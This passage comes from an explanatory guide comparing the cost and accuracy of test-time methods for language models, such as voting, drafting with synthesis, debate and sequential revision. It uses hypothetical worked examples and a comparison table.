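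The operator then runs both methods on 400 questions with known answers, counting a late reply as wrong. Suppose the vote gets 60 questions right that the single trace misses, and misses 12 that the single trace gets right. The net gain of 48 is well above the 17 or so that chance could plausibly explain. The vote adds $131 to the cost of the test, or $2.73 for each extra right answer.

The operator should also compare the vote with a single answer from Claude Fable 5.2, which costs twice as much per token and would cost about $0.16 for an answer of the same length. If Fable scores as well as the vote within the time limit, it is the better choice. Otherwise, the operator should use the vote if an extra right answer is worth at least $2.73.

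### A briefing with no single right answer

The second task is to write a 1,500-token briefing from a 3,000-token source, with no urgent deadline. Because the briefing is free text, voting is not an option. The table uses the same model and prices, and assumes 500 tokens of criticism.

| Option | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 3,000 | 1,500 | $0.04 |
| Draft, criticism and revision | 12,500 | 3,500 | $0.12 |
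| Three drafts and a synthesis | 16,500 | 6,000 | $0.19 |
| One draft after 7,200 tokens of planning | 3,000 | 8,700 | $0.19 |

The last two options cost the same, so the synthesis should be compared with the planned draft. There is little direct evidence about which produces better writing. When Sharma and Chopra had GPT-OSS-120B write jokes, parallel attempts covered more varied ideas and sequential ones used a more varied vocabulary, but neither result shows which jokes were better.

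The operator produces both versions of 100 briefings and shows readers each pair in random order, without saying which method produced each version. Suppose they prefer the synthesis 56 times and the planned draft 44 times. The difference of 12 is below the threshold of 20, so the readers have no clear preference.

A separate check compares every briefing with its source. Suppose that in 20 pairs only the planned draft contains a factual error, and in six pairs only the synthesis does. The difference of 14 exceeds the threshold of about 10, so the operator should choose the synthesis. If the errors had also been evenly split, the operator should choose the planned draft because it is simpler to run.

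### Methods compared

| Method | Answers it suits | Access needed | Token cost | Latency | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One longer trace | Any | An effort setting, or control over when reasoning ends | Grows with the trace | Grows with the trace | Builds on an early mistake |
| Plain vote | Short answers that software can match | Final answers | One trace per vote | Slowest trace, unless the vote stops early | Most traces share an error |
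| Weighted vote | Short answers that software can match | Token probabilities, ratings or a verifier | A vote plus the scoring | Slightly longer than a vote | Wrong answers get high confidence |
| Choice by tests | Programs | A safe place to run them | One trace per program | Slowest program, then the tests | A faulty program passes the tests |
| Choice by a judge | Any | Text of the answers | All answers, plus reading them | Slowest answer, then the judge | No usable choice, or the wrong one |
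| Mixture-of-agents | Free text, or solutions with steps to check | Text of the answers | All answers, plus reading at each layer | Slowest call in every layer | Loses a good point that only one model made |
| Debate | Short answers with reasoning | Text of the answers | One answer per agent per round, plus rereading | Slowest agent in every round | Agents adopt the majority's mistake |
| Sequential revision | Work with reliable feedback | Text of the answers, and the feedback | One answer per attempt, plus rereading | Sum of all attempts | Repeats the previous answer |
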